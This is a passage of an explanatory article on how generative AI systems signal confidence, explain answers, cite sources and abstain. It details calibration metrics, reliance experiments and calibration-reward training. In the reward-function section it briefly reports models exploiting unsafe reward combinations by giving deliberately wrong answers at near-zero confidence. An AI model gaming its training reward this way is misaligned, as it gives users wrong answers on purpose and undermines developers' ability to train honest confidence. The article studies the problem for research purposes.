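# Confidence, explanations, sources and abstention in generative AI: how each mechanism works and whether it helps users

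## What are the four mechanisms, and what would count as a benefit to the user?

Generative AI systems such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude answer questions in fluent prose, and some of what they write is false or unsupported. Researchers call such statements hallucinations. They usually read just like correct statements, so someone who asks for a drug dose, a court case or a closing date can't tell from the text alone whether the answer is right. Developers have four kinds of mechanism for dealing with this. A system can state how confident it is in an answer, explain the answer, show where the answer or a piece of content came from, or decline to answer. All four are meant to help people rely on the AI when it is right and not when it is wrong.

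Reaching that aim requires an accurate signal and people who judge or decide better with it than without it. A system can give an accurate signal without helping anyone, for example when it shows a well-calibrated "70% sure" that users never read.

### Why fluent text can be wrong

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text, and runs the computation again for the next token. Training sets those probabilities. The model first learns to predict the next token in very large amounts of text, and later training pushes it towards answers that raters or automatic graders score highly.

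No step in this loop looks anything up unless the developer adds a search tool. Suppose a model has written "applications close on". If most similar notices in its training text name a Friday, "Friday" can get a high probability even when this year's deadline is a Monday. The probability measures how likely the next piece of text is, not whether the statement is true. Likely text is often true because much of the training text is true, but the grammar and tone are just as good when it is false.

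Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, cite theoretical work concluding that no model can be correct on every possible input, so better models should hallucinate less often but not stop entirely. They also cite experiments in which people found fluent, well-structured answers more trustworthy, regardless of accuracy. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, also describe people mistaking polish for reliability, and point out that a confident tone or neat citations can make an answer read like an expert's.

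### One question, four answers

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) uses an invented exchange in which a user asks when applications to an agency close and the assistant answers that they close on Friday. Each of the four mechanisms would change that answer in a different way.

With a stated confidence, the answer becomes "Friday, and I'm about 70% sure". When the model writes the figure itself, researchers call it verbalized confidence. Software can also compute a figure from the token probabilities, or from how often the model repeats an answer when asked again. The 70% figure is calibrated if 70% of the answers given with it are right. A calibrated figure gives the user some idea of how useful it would be to check the answer, though the user still can't tell from it whether this particular answer is wrong.

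With an explanation, the assistant adds that the agency always closes its rounds on the last Friday of the month, and that this Friday is the last one. The user can then test both claims, and can check the second against a calendar. The explanation may follow the answer, or it may be a chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before or with its answer. An explanation is faithful if it reports what actually produced the answer. This one would be unfaithful if the model reached the date some other way and the rule about last Fridays were just a plausible reason that fits it.

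When the assistant gives a source, it links to the agency's notice. Biswas and Lin distinguish this from merely writing "according to the agency's official notice", which suggests evidence without showing it. Such wording is far more common than links. In 368,644 exchanges where a user replied to a checkable claim or recommendation, 31.9% of the assistants' answers invoked research, experts or some other outside authority, and 1.33% contained a written-out web address. The conversations date from 2023 to 2025, and the saved records may lack links that users saw on screen. Provenance means where something came from, including who or what made a piece of content. If the user found the deadline on a picture of a poster, signed metadata, a watermark or a visible label could record that an AI system had made or edited the picture, but not whether the date was right.

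When the assistant abstains, it says that it can't confirm the date and may suggest the agency's website. It withholds the answer because the answer is likely to be wrong or lacks support, not because the request is harmful. It can also abstain in part, for instance by giving the month but not the day. Some of the answers it withholds would have been correct, a problem called over-abstention.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

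Trust is the user's attitude toward the system, trustworthiness is roughly how good and dependable the system is at the task, and reliance is the user adopting the system's answer or acting on it. People often say that mechanisms like these should "build trust", which conflates the three.

Trust, reliance and trustworthiness don't always match in practice. An employee with an hour to finish a report may distrust a chatbot and use its figures anyway. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, argue that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, because time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what people do. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) notes that users can't observe trustworthiness directly and have to infer it from cues. So if a questionnaire finds higher trust after an interface change,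 it remains unclear whether people now accept more right answers, more wrong ones, or the same ones as before.

Overreliance is accepting wrong AI output, and underreliance is rejecting correct AI output. Appropriate reliance is accepting correct output and rejecting wrong output. Experimenters can count all three because they are behaviours.

### The judge-advisor experiment

The usual way of measuring appropriate reliance comes from older research on how people take advice from each other. In a judge-advisor experiment, the participant (the judge) answers a question alone, sees the AI's answer (the advice), and then gives a final answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance, and 20 of them used this design.

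The first answer is there because agreement proves little. If a participant had already settled on Friday and the AI then says Friday, the final "Friday" shows no influence of the AI. The informative cases are those where exactly one of the two starts out right, and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) lists four outcomes for them:

| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
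| wrong | right | right | correct reliance on the AI |
| wrong | right | wrong | underreliance |
| right | wrong | wrong | overreliance |
| right | wrong | right | correct self-reliance |

*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) uses two proportions derived from these. One is how often participants who are initially wrong switch to correct advice, and the other is how often participants who are initially right keep their answer when the advice is wrong. Both are needed because a participant who never changes an answer scores zero on the first and perfectly on the second, while one who always follows the AI's advice scores perfectly on the first and zero on the second.

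Schoeffer and colleagues note that many real decisions involve no independent first answer, and that participants in this design may cling to theirs once they have committed to it. Ibrahim and colleagues think the framework fits chatbots poorly, because a conversation has no single moment of advice, an answer can be half right, and a user may reject the conclusion but absorb the framing. They would give more weight to outcomes, such as whether the user got what they needed. The table also leaves out the participant who starts out wrong, sees wrong advice and still ends up right. A link can bring this about when it leads to a date that neither the user nor the model had.

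I'd still keep the design's basic lesson, that right and wrong advice need separate counts.

### A hundred questions

Take an AI that gets 74 of 100 questions right, and a user who is right half the time after rejecting its answer.

| What the user does | Right answers accepted | Right after rejecting | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| accepts everything | 74 | 0 | 74 |
| rejects 14 of the 26 wrong answers and 4 of the 74 right ones | 70 | 9 | 79 |
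| rejects half of everything | 37 | 25 | 62 |
| rejects all 26 wrong answers and no right ones | 74 | 13 | 87 |

A user who rejects half of all answers out of plain distrust loses twelve correct ones, so lower trust alone is not a benefit. In the survey by Ryser and colleagues, 31% of 187 chatbot users described a significant loss of trust after experiences with hallucinations. That loss of trust may have made them better at catching errors, or it may have moved them towards the behaviour in the third row.

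The second and third rows also show why counting overreliance alone is misleading. The selective user accepts 12 wrong answers and the indiscriminate user accepts 13, so their overreliance is almost the same. Nearly all of the difference between 79 and 62 comes from the right answers they reject, 4 for the selective user and 37 for the indiscriminate one.

In general, if the user rejects *w* wrong answers and *r* right ones, and is then right with probability *h*, the total is

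74 + *h*·*w* − (1 − *h*)·*r*.

When *h* is one half, rejecting answers helps the user if they reject more wrong answers than right ones. A user who rejects at random gains only if *h* is above 74%, and would then do better to ignore the AI altogether.

Schoeffer and colleagues work through a similar case with yes-or-no decisions, where overriding a wrong recommendation always gives the right answer. Their AI is right on 7 of 10 decisions, and the person follows 7 of its 10 recommendations. With that same amount of reliance, the final score can be anything from 40% to 100%, depending on which three recommendations the person overrides, and someone who can't tell good recommendations from bad would average 58%.

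Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) build this separation into their definitions in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They were responding to conflicting evidence about whether people follow AI too little or too much. In many experiments, people with AI help do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they follow it too little. But most of their errors come from accepting wrong recommendations, which suggests that they follow it too much. Guo and colleagues define reliance as the probability of choosing the AI's recommendation when it differs from the person's own. They then split the shortfall from ideal performance into a loss from following the AI too often or too rarely and a loss from following it on the wrong occasions. A warning banner that makes everyone more cautious can reduce only the first loss.

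Their baseline is the better of the person alone and the AI alone. This choice matters because if the user in the example would get 50 questions right unaided, even the indiscriminate score of 62 looks like a success, though it falls short of the AI's 74. The most direct way to judge a signal such as a confidence figure is to compare people who see the AI's answer with the signal to people who see the same answer without it. Comparing their scores with the AI's own then shows whether they would have done better to accept every answer. Guo and colleagues also score decisions by their payoff, since a missed deadline can do far more harm than a needless look at a website.

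### Five conditions for a benefit

A signal can move a user from 74 towards 79 only if it is accurate, the user notices it, understands it and acts on it, and there is a better option than accepting the answer. Later sections test each mechanism against these five conditions. Part of the list has a precedent in a psychological model by Schlicker and colleagues, summarised in *Trust in AI* (2024). In that model, people judge a system's trustworthiness well only when relevant cues are available and they detect and correctly interpret them. The model does not cover whether users act on that judgement or have a better option than accepting the answer.

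Here, a signal is accurate only if it differs between right and wrong answers. If the AI in the example attached "74% sure" to every answer, the figure would be perfectly calibrated, but the user could not use it to choose which answers to reject.

*Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (2025) points out that users also judge a system by cues that have little to do with its quality, such as the design of its interface. A small grey warning competes with those cues for attention, so users may not notice it. If the user in the second row notices the signal only half the time, and otherwise accepts the answer, the expected gain falls from five correct answers to two and a half.

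A user can also notice a signal but misread it. They may assume that a link proves the linked page supports the claim, or that an AI label on a picture means the picture shows something false.

Acting on a signal takes effort, and Raees and Papangelis describe people weighing that effort against what a correct answer is worth to them. Feeling better informed is no substitute for a correct answer. In one experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), adding an explanation to the AI's prediction made participants more confident but did not further improve accuracy.

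A user who rejects an answer needs something better to do instead. The example assumes that the user has a 50% chance of getting the right answer after each rejection. If that chance falls to 20%, the selective user gets 73.6 correct answers on average, slightly fewer than by accepting everything, even though the signal is just as accurate and the user follows it just as closely. A mechanism can itself provide the better alternative. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested different kinds of AI assistance for raters checking factual claims, on cases where the AI's confidence was low. Showing raters only the evidence, along with search results, was the one form of help that improved their accuracy when the AI's judgement was right and did not reduce it when the judgement was wrong. The paper suggests that the evidence may have remained useful even where the AI had drawn the wrong conclusion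 from it.

Abstention depends on this condition more than the other mechanisms do. If the AI withheld the same 18 answers that the selective user rejects, the user would not have to interpret a signal and could still get 79 right by answering those questions without its help. A user with no other way to find out would have 70 right answers, 12 wrong ones and 18 blanks.

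## How is a language model's confidence measured and calibrated?

To check whether a model's "70% sure" is accurate, researchers need a large batch of answers, each given a confidence figure and marked right or wrong. A single answer isn't enough, because it can only be right or wrong. Researchers usually compare confidence with correctness using expected calibration error, the Brier score or AUROC, and a model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

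### Scoring a confidence figure

Take again the AI that gets 74 of 100 questions right, and suppose it attaches three levels of confidence to its answers.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40 | 38 | 95% |
| 75% | 40 | 30 | 75% |
| 30% | 20 | 6 | 30% |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The software sorts answers into bins by stated confidence, finds the gap in each bin, and weights it by the number of answers there:

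ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |share right − average confidence|

All three gaps in the table are zero, so the model is perfectly calibrated. If it gave the same answers but stated 95% every time, all 100 would fall into one bin with a gap of 95 − 74 = 21 points. Stating 74% every time, as described earlier, would also give a calibration error of zero, although it wouldn't show which answers are wrong. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason for never reporting calibration error alone.

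The result also depends on the bins. Suppose a model gives 20 answers with 72% confidence, all correct, and 20 with 78% confidence, half of them correct. In a bin from 70% to 80%, average confidence and accuracy are both 75%, so the underconfidence in the first group cancels out the overconfidence in the second. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, complain that researchers rarely justify their choice of bins.

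The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. It doesn't require sorting answers into bins. A wrong answer scores 0.9025 at 95% confidence and 0.09 at 30%, and lower scores are better.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The 74 right and 26 wrong answers in the example form 1,924 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 1,332 of them and the two tie in 460, so AUROC is (1,332 + 230) ÷ 1,924, or 0.81. Random confidence values would give 0.5.

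Here are four ways of attaching confidence to the same 100 answers. The last keeps the three groups but inflates their figures.

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95%, 75%, 30% | 0 | 0.136 | 0.81 |
| always 74% | 0 | 0.192 | 0.50 |
| always 95% | 0.21 | 0.237 | 0.50 |
| 99%, 95%, 90% | 0.22 | 0.225 | 0.81 |

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider ranking less useful in practice than calibration. The table gives some reason to doubt that. A user who is right half the time unaided could replace the 20 weakest answers with their own and end up with 78 right instead of 74. The perfectly calibrated 74% doesn't allow this, but the inflated figures in the last row do, if the user has learned that 90% is low for this model.

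### Getting a figure out of the model

Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. Long answers therefore tend to score low: ten tokens at 90% each multiply to 35%. Researchers often correct for length by taking the geometric mean, which is 90% in this example. Both figures apply only to one particular wording. If the model is equally likely to write "Friday" or "this coming Friday", the probability is split between the two phrasings, and each scores lower than the model's overall probability for that date.

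Chain of thought also inflates token probabilities. Once the reasoning text contains "so the answer is Friday", the model is nearly certain to repeat "Friday", whether or not it is correct. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, measured this on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. The average probability of the answer tokens had a calibration error of 0.36, but it still ranked correct answers above wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.72, the highest of the seven methods compared. Many companies don't give outsiders access to token probabilities, which limits the method's use.

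Software can also prompt the model to check its own answer. It puts the question and the proposed answer into a new prompt, has the model label the answer true or false, and records the probability of the token "True". The wording of the answer then matters less, because the model is evaluating a finished statement. But the same gap in knowledge that produced a wrong answer may also lead the model to label it true. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that models with conversational training assign significantly higher confidence to an answer presented as their own than to the same answer presented as the user's. In a variant of this method, developers train a separate classifier on answers already marked right or wrong. Such a classifier reached a calibration error of 0.07 in the HotpotQA test, but it required training and running a second large model.

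Verbalized confidence is easier to get because the prompt just asks for an answer and a number from 0 to 100. This works with any chatbot, but the numbers tend to be coarse. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that in one test, 91.4% of the numbers from ordinary chat models were multiples of five, compared with 61.1% for reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering. The numbers also tend to be high. Wang and colleagues sampled ten answers per mathematics question from three smaller models. Fewer than 5% of the responses had a stated confidence below 50%, and high values were also common among the wrong answers.

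Models can instead express confidence in words such as "probably", but someone then has to decide what number each word stands for. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) used human ratings to build a table of 115 such expressions, in which "tossup" is 0.50 and "definite" is 0.99. They used it to score the wording of GPT-4o (2024) and DeepSeek-V3.1 (2025). The scores separated right from wrong answers better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and test. The exception was GPT-4o on school mathematics problems, where they did worse than chance. The researchers then fitted a separate number to each expression for each model, based on how often answers containing it were right. This worked about as well as methods that need several samples.

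In sampling methods, the model answers the same question repeatedly, with some randomness in the choice of tokens. If seven of ten answers are "Friday", the confidence in Friday is 70%. Generating ten answers takes about ten times the computation of generating one, and the software has to detect when differently worded answers mean the same thing.

Semantic entropy deals with the wording explicitly. The software first groups the samples by meaning, typically with a model that checks whether each of two answers implies the other. It then computes the entropy over the groups, a measure of how spread out they are:

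*H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*

where *p* is each group's share of the samples (some versions weight samples by their probability). Suppose ten differently worded answers about the deadline comprise seven that mean Friday, two that mean Monday and one that means Thursday. Their semantic entropy is 0.80. If all ten meant Friday it would be 0, and if all ten meant something different it would be 2.30. Without the grouping, the software would treat ten wordings as ten answers and get 2.30 even when all of them meant Friday.

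Entropy isn't a probability of being right, so researchers can't calculate its calibration error until they convert it to one, but they can still measure its AUROC. None of these methods is best everywhere. In the tests by Duan and colleagues, GPT-4o's verbal expressions of doubt beat semantic entropy by 5.6 points of AUROC on science questions, but they were weaker than the strong alternatives across a wider range of tests.

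High entropy also doesn't show why the samples disagree. The model may lack the fact (epistemic uncertainty), in which case more information about the agency would help. Or the user may not have said which of the agency's two grant rounds they meant (aleatoric uncertainty), in which case the model should ask.

### Recalibration after training

If a model's confidence scores are too high, a developer can correct them without changing the model, but this requires a set of questions with known answers, set aside for the purpose. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) lists temperature scaling, Platt scaling and histogram binning as common corrections.

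Temperature scaling works on logits, the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities. The developer divides them all by one number *T*, the temperature, and picks the value that best fits the known answers. A temperature above 1 pulls the probabilities together and lowers confidence. For a single confidence figure *c*, the logit is ln(*c* ÷ (1 − *c*)), which is 2.94 for a confidence of 95% and 1.05 for 74%. For the model whose confidence is always 95%, dividing by *T* = 2.8 therefore lowers every figure to 74%. Its calibration error drops from 21 points to almost zero, but its AUROC stays at 0.50 because every answer still has the same confidence.

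The model with inflated figures of 99%, 95% and 90% is harder to calibrate. Its answers at 90% confidence are right only 30% of the time, and temperature scaling can't move a figure from above 50% to below it. Platt scaling can, because it uses a constant as well as a multiplier. Histogram binning replaces each figure with the share of right answers observed in its bin, so 99%, 95% and 90% become 95%, 75% and 30%. Each bin needs enough questions with known answers for those shares to be reliable.

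All of these corrections rely on future questions resembling the ones used to fit them. They also mostly keep the answers in the same order, so a score that ranks answers badly usually still does after correction.

### Rewarding honest probabilities

Training can instead change the confidence figures the model produces. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a question, a program gives each a reward, and training makes high-reward text more likely. The standard reward for reasoning models is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess stated with certainty gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, so this reward does not train the model to state its confidence accurately.

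A proper scoring rule fixes this. Under such a rule, the best expected score comes from stating the true probability, and the Brier score is an example. Suppose an answer has a probability *p* of being right and the model states *q*. With probability *p* the penalty is (1 − *q*)², and otherwise it is *q*². The expected penalty is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

The model can't change the first term by stating a different number, and the second term is zero only when *q* = *p*. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.21 if the model states 70% and 0.27 if it states 95%. If the penalty were the distance between the stated figure and the outcome instead of its square, the average would be 0.42 for stating 70% and only 0.30 for stating 100%, so the model would score better by exaggerating.

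The Brier penalty alone has a flaw, though. A model with a 60% chance of being right expects to lose 0.24 even when it states 60%. It could lose nothing by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0%. Damani and colleagues therefore add the penalty to the ordinary reward for a right answer, in a method they call RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The expected reward is then

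*p* − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*q* − *p*)² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

A model that states the true probability *p* that its answer is right scores *p*² on average, so it also scores higher by choosing the answer most likely to be right. The answer with a 60% chance of being right now scores 0.36, while the deliberately wrong one scores 0.

With some proper scoring rules, this combination can reward a model more for a deliberately wrong answer than for its best attempt. The logarithmic rule gives ln *q* for a right answer and ln(1 − *q*) for a wrong one, where *q* is the stated confidence. When a reward of 1 for correctness is added, an answer with a 50% chance of being right scores −0.19 on average at best, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence near zero scores almost 0. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence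 calibration*, identified which combinations avoid this problem. The Brier penalty does so as long as its weight is no greater than that of correctness. They also found models exploiting unsafe rewards on some questions in ordinary datasets, which Damani and colleagues had predicted but not observed.

On familiar material, RLCR greatly improved calibration with little loss of accuracy. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on HotpotQA questions from which they had removed some of the relevant paragraphs. Ordinary reinforcement learning gave 63.0% accuracy, a calibration error of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. RLCR gave 62.1% accuracy, a calibration error of 0.03 and an AUROC of 0.69.

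Wang and colleagues got a less encouraging result when they applied RLCR to a newer model, Qwen3-8B, on mathematics. Calibration error fell, but AUROC did not rise. They attribute this to the confidence figures the model tended to state before the training. Reinforcement learning can reward only figures that the model actually produces, and a model that almost always states 90% or more hardly ever states 40%. In their analysis, the pressure to change how often a figure appears is proportional to how often it already appears. The model therefore moved between a few high values until its average confidence matched its accuracy, like the model in the example that always states 74%. The different material may also explain part of the contrast with HotpotQA, where a missing paragraph gives the model a visible reason for doubt.

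Wang and colleagues' remedy is to teach the model a wider range of confidence figures before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 answers to each question and give each answer a target halfway between the percentage of the 50 that are right and the answer's own score, which is 100% if it is right and 0% if it is wrong. If 30 of the 50 are right, the right answers get a target of 80% and the wrong ones 30%. The model then trains on equal numbers of examples at each target. From wrong answers it learns only the confidence figure, not the reasoning. Adding this step improved both calibration and discrimination with all five reinforcement learning methods they tried, across 16 sets of questions.

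### How well calibrated current models are

Developers publish little about their models' calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports of nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration figures in any of them. Most measurements come from outside researchers, who usually have to rely on verbalized confidence.

Michael and colleagues registered their analysis in advance and tested 11 models released in 2024 and 2025. Average confidence was 88% and accuracy 79%. The gap depended heavily on difficulty. In one task, the model was given a person's sex and current age, guessed the age at which the person would die, and stated the probability that the guess would fall within a certain number of years. Actuarial tables supplied the true probability. When the guess had to be within one year, average confidence was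 34.2% and the true probability 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, confidence was 80.5% and the true probability 92.0%. Confidence fell as the task got harder, but not by enough, a pattern psychologists call the hard-easy effect when it occurs in people.

Some models from early 2026 do much better on moderately hard questions. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model of the same generation, scored 0.367. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for picking one of the four options at random and stating 25% confidence.

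ffrench-Constant and colleagues treat the Brier score as a measure of calibration, but it also improves with accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7% of the time, so a constant figure of 82.7% would have given it 0.143. Its 0.103 means that its confidence did carry information about individual answers. The comparison between models is harder to read, because a lower score can come from more right answers, better figures, or both.

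The same two leading models look far worse on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. Its calibration error squares the gaps before averaging them and then takes the root, which gives large gaps more weight. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) reported errors above 80% and accuracy below 10% for the models tested at its launch. An encyclopedia article, *Humanity's Last Exam*, reproduces Scale AI's figures from February 2026, which are better but still poor:

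| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67% |

On *ConfidenceBench*, Claude Opus 4.6 was somewhat underconfident on all four types of question. The difference fits the hard-easy effect, though the choice of questions probably exaggerates it. Contributors could submit only questions that several leading models had answered incorrectly, which favours questions that models get wrong with high confidence. The same article also cites an outside investigation suggesting that about 30% of the official answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. A model that confidently gives the true answer to such a question would be scored as overconfident.

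The gap between confidence and accuracy is even larger in research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra pick open geometry conjectures that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling. On the 87 conjectures that were clearly stated and still open, its average forecast was 61.7%, but it settled only nine (10.3%). Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by stating 50% each time. Its forecasts still ranked the conjectures it settled above those it didn't more often than chance, with an AUROC of 0.714. It settled four of the 17 conjectures with forecasts of 75% or more, and five of the other 70. This ranking is encouraging but not a firm result, because there were only nine successes and some shared a method of proof. The model was also forecasting work it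 had yet to do, which is different from stating confidence in a finished answer.

### The effects of post-training and long reasoning

Post-training is all the training that comes after a model has learned to predict text. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense summarise earlier work, including OpenAI's report on GPT-4, as showing that models' token probabilities are fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before post-training and less so after it. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* cites evidence that after training on human preferences, the confidence a model states in words can be more reliable than its token probabilities.

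In experiments by Damani and colleagues, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the calibration error of the model's verbalized confidence on HotpotQA from 0.53 to 0.37. The error probably fell only because more of the answers were right. The trained model was right 63% of the time and had an AUROC of 0.50, which is consistent with stating nearly 100% confidence on every question. On six other sets of questions, where accuracy barely changed, the error rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

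Evidence conflicts on whether long reasoning improves calibration. On Michael and colleagues' life-expectancy task, reasoning models had an average calibration error of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for chat models. The reasoning models were mostly newer, so reasoning may not fully explain the difference. Comparisons within one model avoid this problem. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that reasoning models became better calibrated as their chain of thought unfolded, but forcing them to continue for longer did not reliably improve calibration further. GPT-5 shows a similar pattern on *ConfidenceBench*, with Brier scores of 0.141 at low reasoning effort, 0.117 at standard and 0.121 at high.

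In other tests, more reasoning made calibration worse. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash judged how confident experts were in statements about climate science. Its overconfidence grew from 6% with no reasoning to 21.3% with a budget of 384 tokens. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) found that, on questions models got wrong at every level of reasoning effort, calibration error rose from low to high effort by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude. Because all of these answers were wrong, the rise means that more reasoning made the models more confident in their mistakes, but the test can't show whether it also raised their confidence in right answers.

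*Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025), by contrast, found that longer reasoning was associated with lower, more realistic confidence on tasks where a model must find as many correct solutions as it can. A possible explanation for most of these results is that reasoning helps when it can reveal an error or a missed solution. When the model lacks a fact, more reasoning may only add arguments for the answer it already has. None of these experiments tests this explanation directly.

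### New domains, repeated errors and long answers

Calibration on one kind of question carries over only partly to another. The RLCR model with a calibration error of 0.03 on HotpotQA had an average error of 0.21 on the six other datasets, which was still the best result of any method in the comparison. The separately trained classifier's error rose from 0.07 to 0.24, and the error of a simpler classifier that used the model's internal activations rose from 0.10 to 0.38. Wang and colleagues saw the same weakness between two sets of mathematics problems, where accuracy was 39.1% lower on the harder set but average confidence was only 9.7% lower. A developer who calibrates a model on general knowledge therefore can't assume that "90% sure" will be equally reliable for questions about tax law.

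Sampling methods measure how consistently a model gives an answer, so they fail when it makes the same mistake every time. If last year's deadline appears often in the training text, ten samples may all give that date. Agreement is then 100% and semantic entropy is 0, even though the date is wrong. Users could catch the error by checking the agency's website, but more samples from the same model wouldn't help. Abbasli, Toyoda and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models*, likewise warn that sampling gives overconfident results when the underlying predictions are badly calibrated.

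It is unclear what a single confidence figure refers to when an answer is long. Suppose an assistant describes a grant in three sentences and has a 95% chance of being right about the deadline, 75% about the maximum award and 30% about who may apply. If these are independent, the chance that the whole answer is right is 21%, while the average is 67%. The user couldn't tell from either number that the eligibility rules should be checked first. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider confidence in open-ended writing an unsolved problem, because researchers have no agreed definition of either the confidence of a long text or its correctness. Tan and colleagues describe one approach, which trains the model to give a confidence figure for each sentence and rewards it according to whether a judge finds that sentence factually correct. The training then depends on how well the judge can check facts,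 and a single sentence can still combine a certain claim with a guess.

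## Do people judge answers better when they see a model's confidence?

Chatbots usually show users only the text of an answer, even when the software could compute a fairly good confidence score. Researchers have tried showing confidence as a percentage, a label, a hedging phrase or coloured words. These cues change how people rate and use answers, but only some experiments found that they improved people's decisions.

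### What readers infer from the text alone

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well a model's answers convey its confidence to readers. They picked questions on which the models' confidence ranged from low to high, so the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. Participants read each question with the model's answer and explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. They weren't shown the model's confidence score, which came from token probabilities. The table compares how well that score and the participants' estimates separated right from wrong answers, measured by AUROC.

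| Model and questions | Model's score | Readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The readers did only slightly better than chance. On the multiple-choice questions they also thought the models were more accurate than they were.

In a second experiment, the models wrote that they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure, and added a long explanation, a short one or none. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. People judged answers more likely to be right when the wording was more confident and when the explanation was longer. The extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones, as AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a bare statement of about nine words. All three models are now old, but this result is about how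 people read, so it may well hold for newer ones.

Steyvers and colleagues then simulated an assistant whose wording matches its confidence by keeping only the judgements where the two agreed. Readers' calibration and discrimination improved, but the accuracy of their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not.

The likely reason is that participants had no better answer than the model's. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Picking at random from the other three options would have been right about 20% of the time, so participants knew something about the subject, but less than the model did.

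### What phrases and percentages mean to people

Small changes in wording can have large effects. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on an answer depending on the phrase that introduced it:

| Phrase | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm not 100% sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
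| "I am sure it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

Someone who is 95% sure could truthfully say "I'm not 100% sure", yet people relied on that phrase as rarely as on "I'm not sure". Both phrasings also included "maybe", which may explain part of this. A model that adds such a phrase out of routine caution could lead people to reject many correct answers. The difference between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" deserves less weight because the percentages are all multiples of four, which would fit about 25 judgements per phrase, too few to measure small differences well.

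Models also use these phrases differently from people. The numbers that Duan and colleagues fitted to GPT-4o's phrases, based on its right and wrong answers to science questions, were sometimes far from the human ratings:

| Phrase | Human rating | Fitted to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| "sure" | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| "almost certain" | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| "I think" | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| "very likely" | 0.85 | 0.36 |
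| "likely" | 0.66 | 0.00 |

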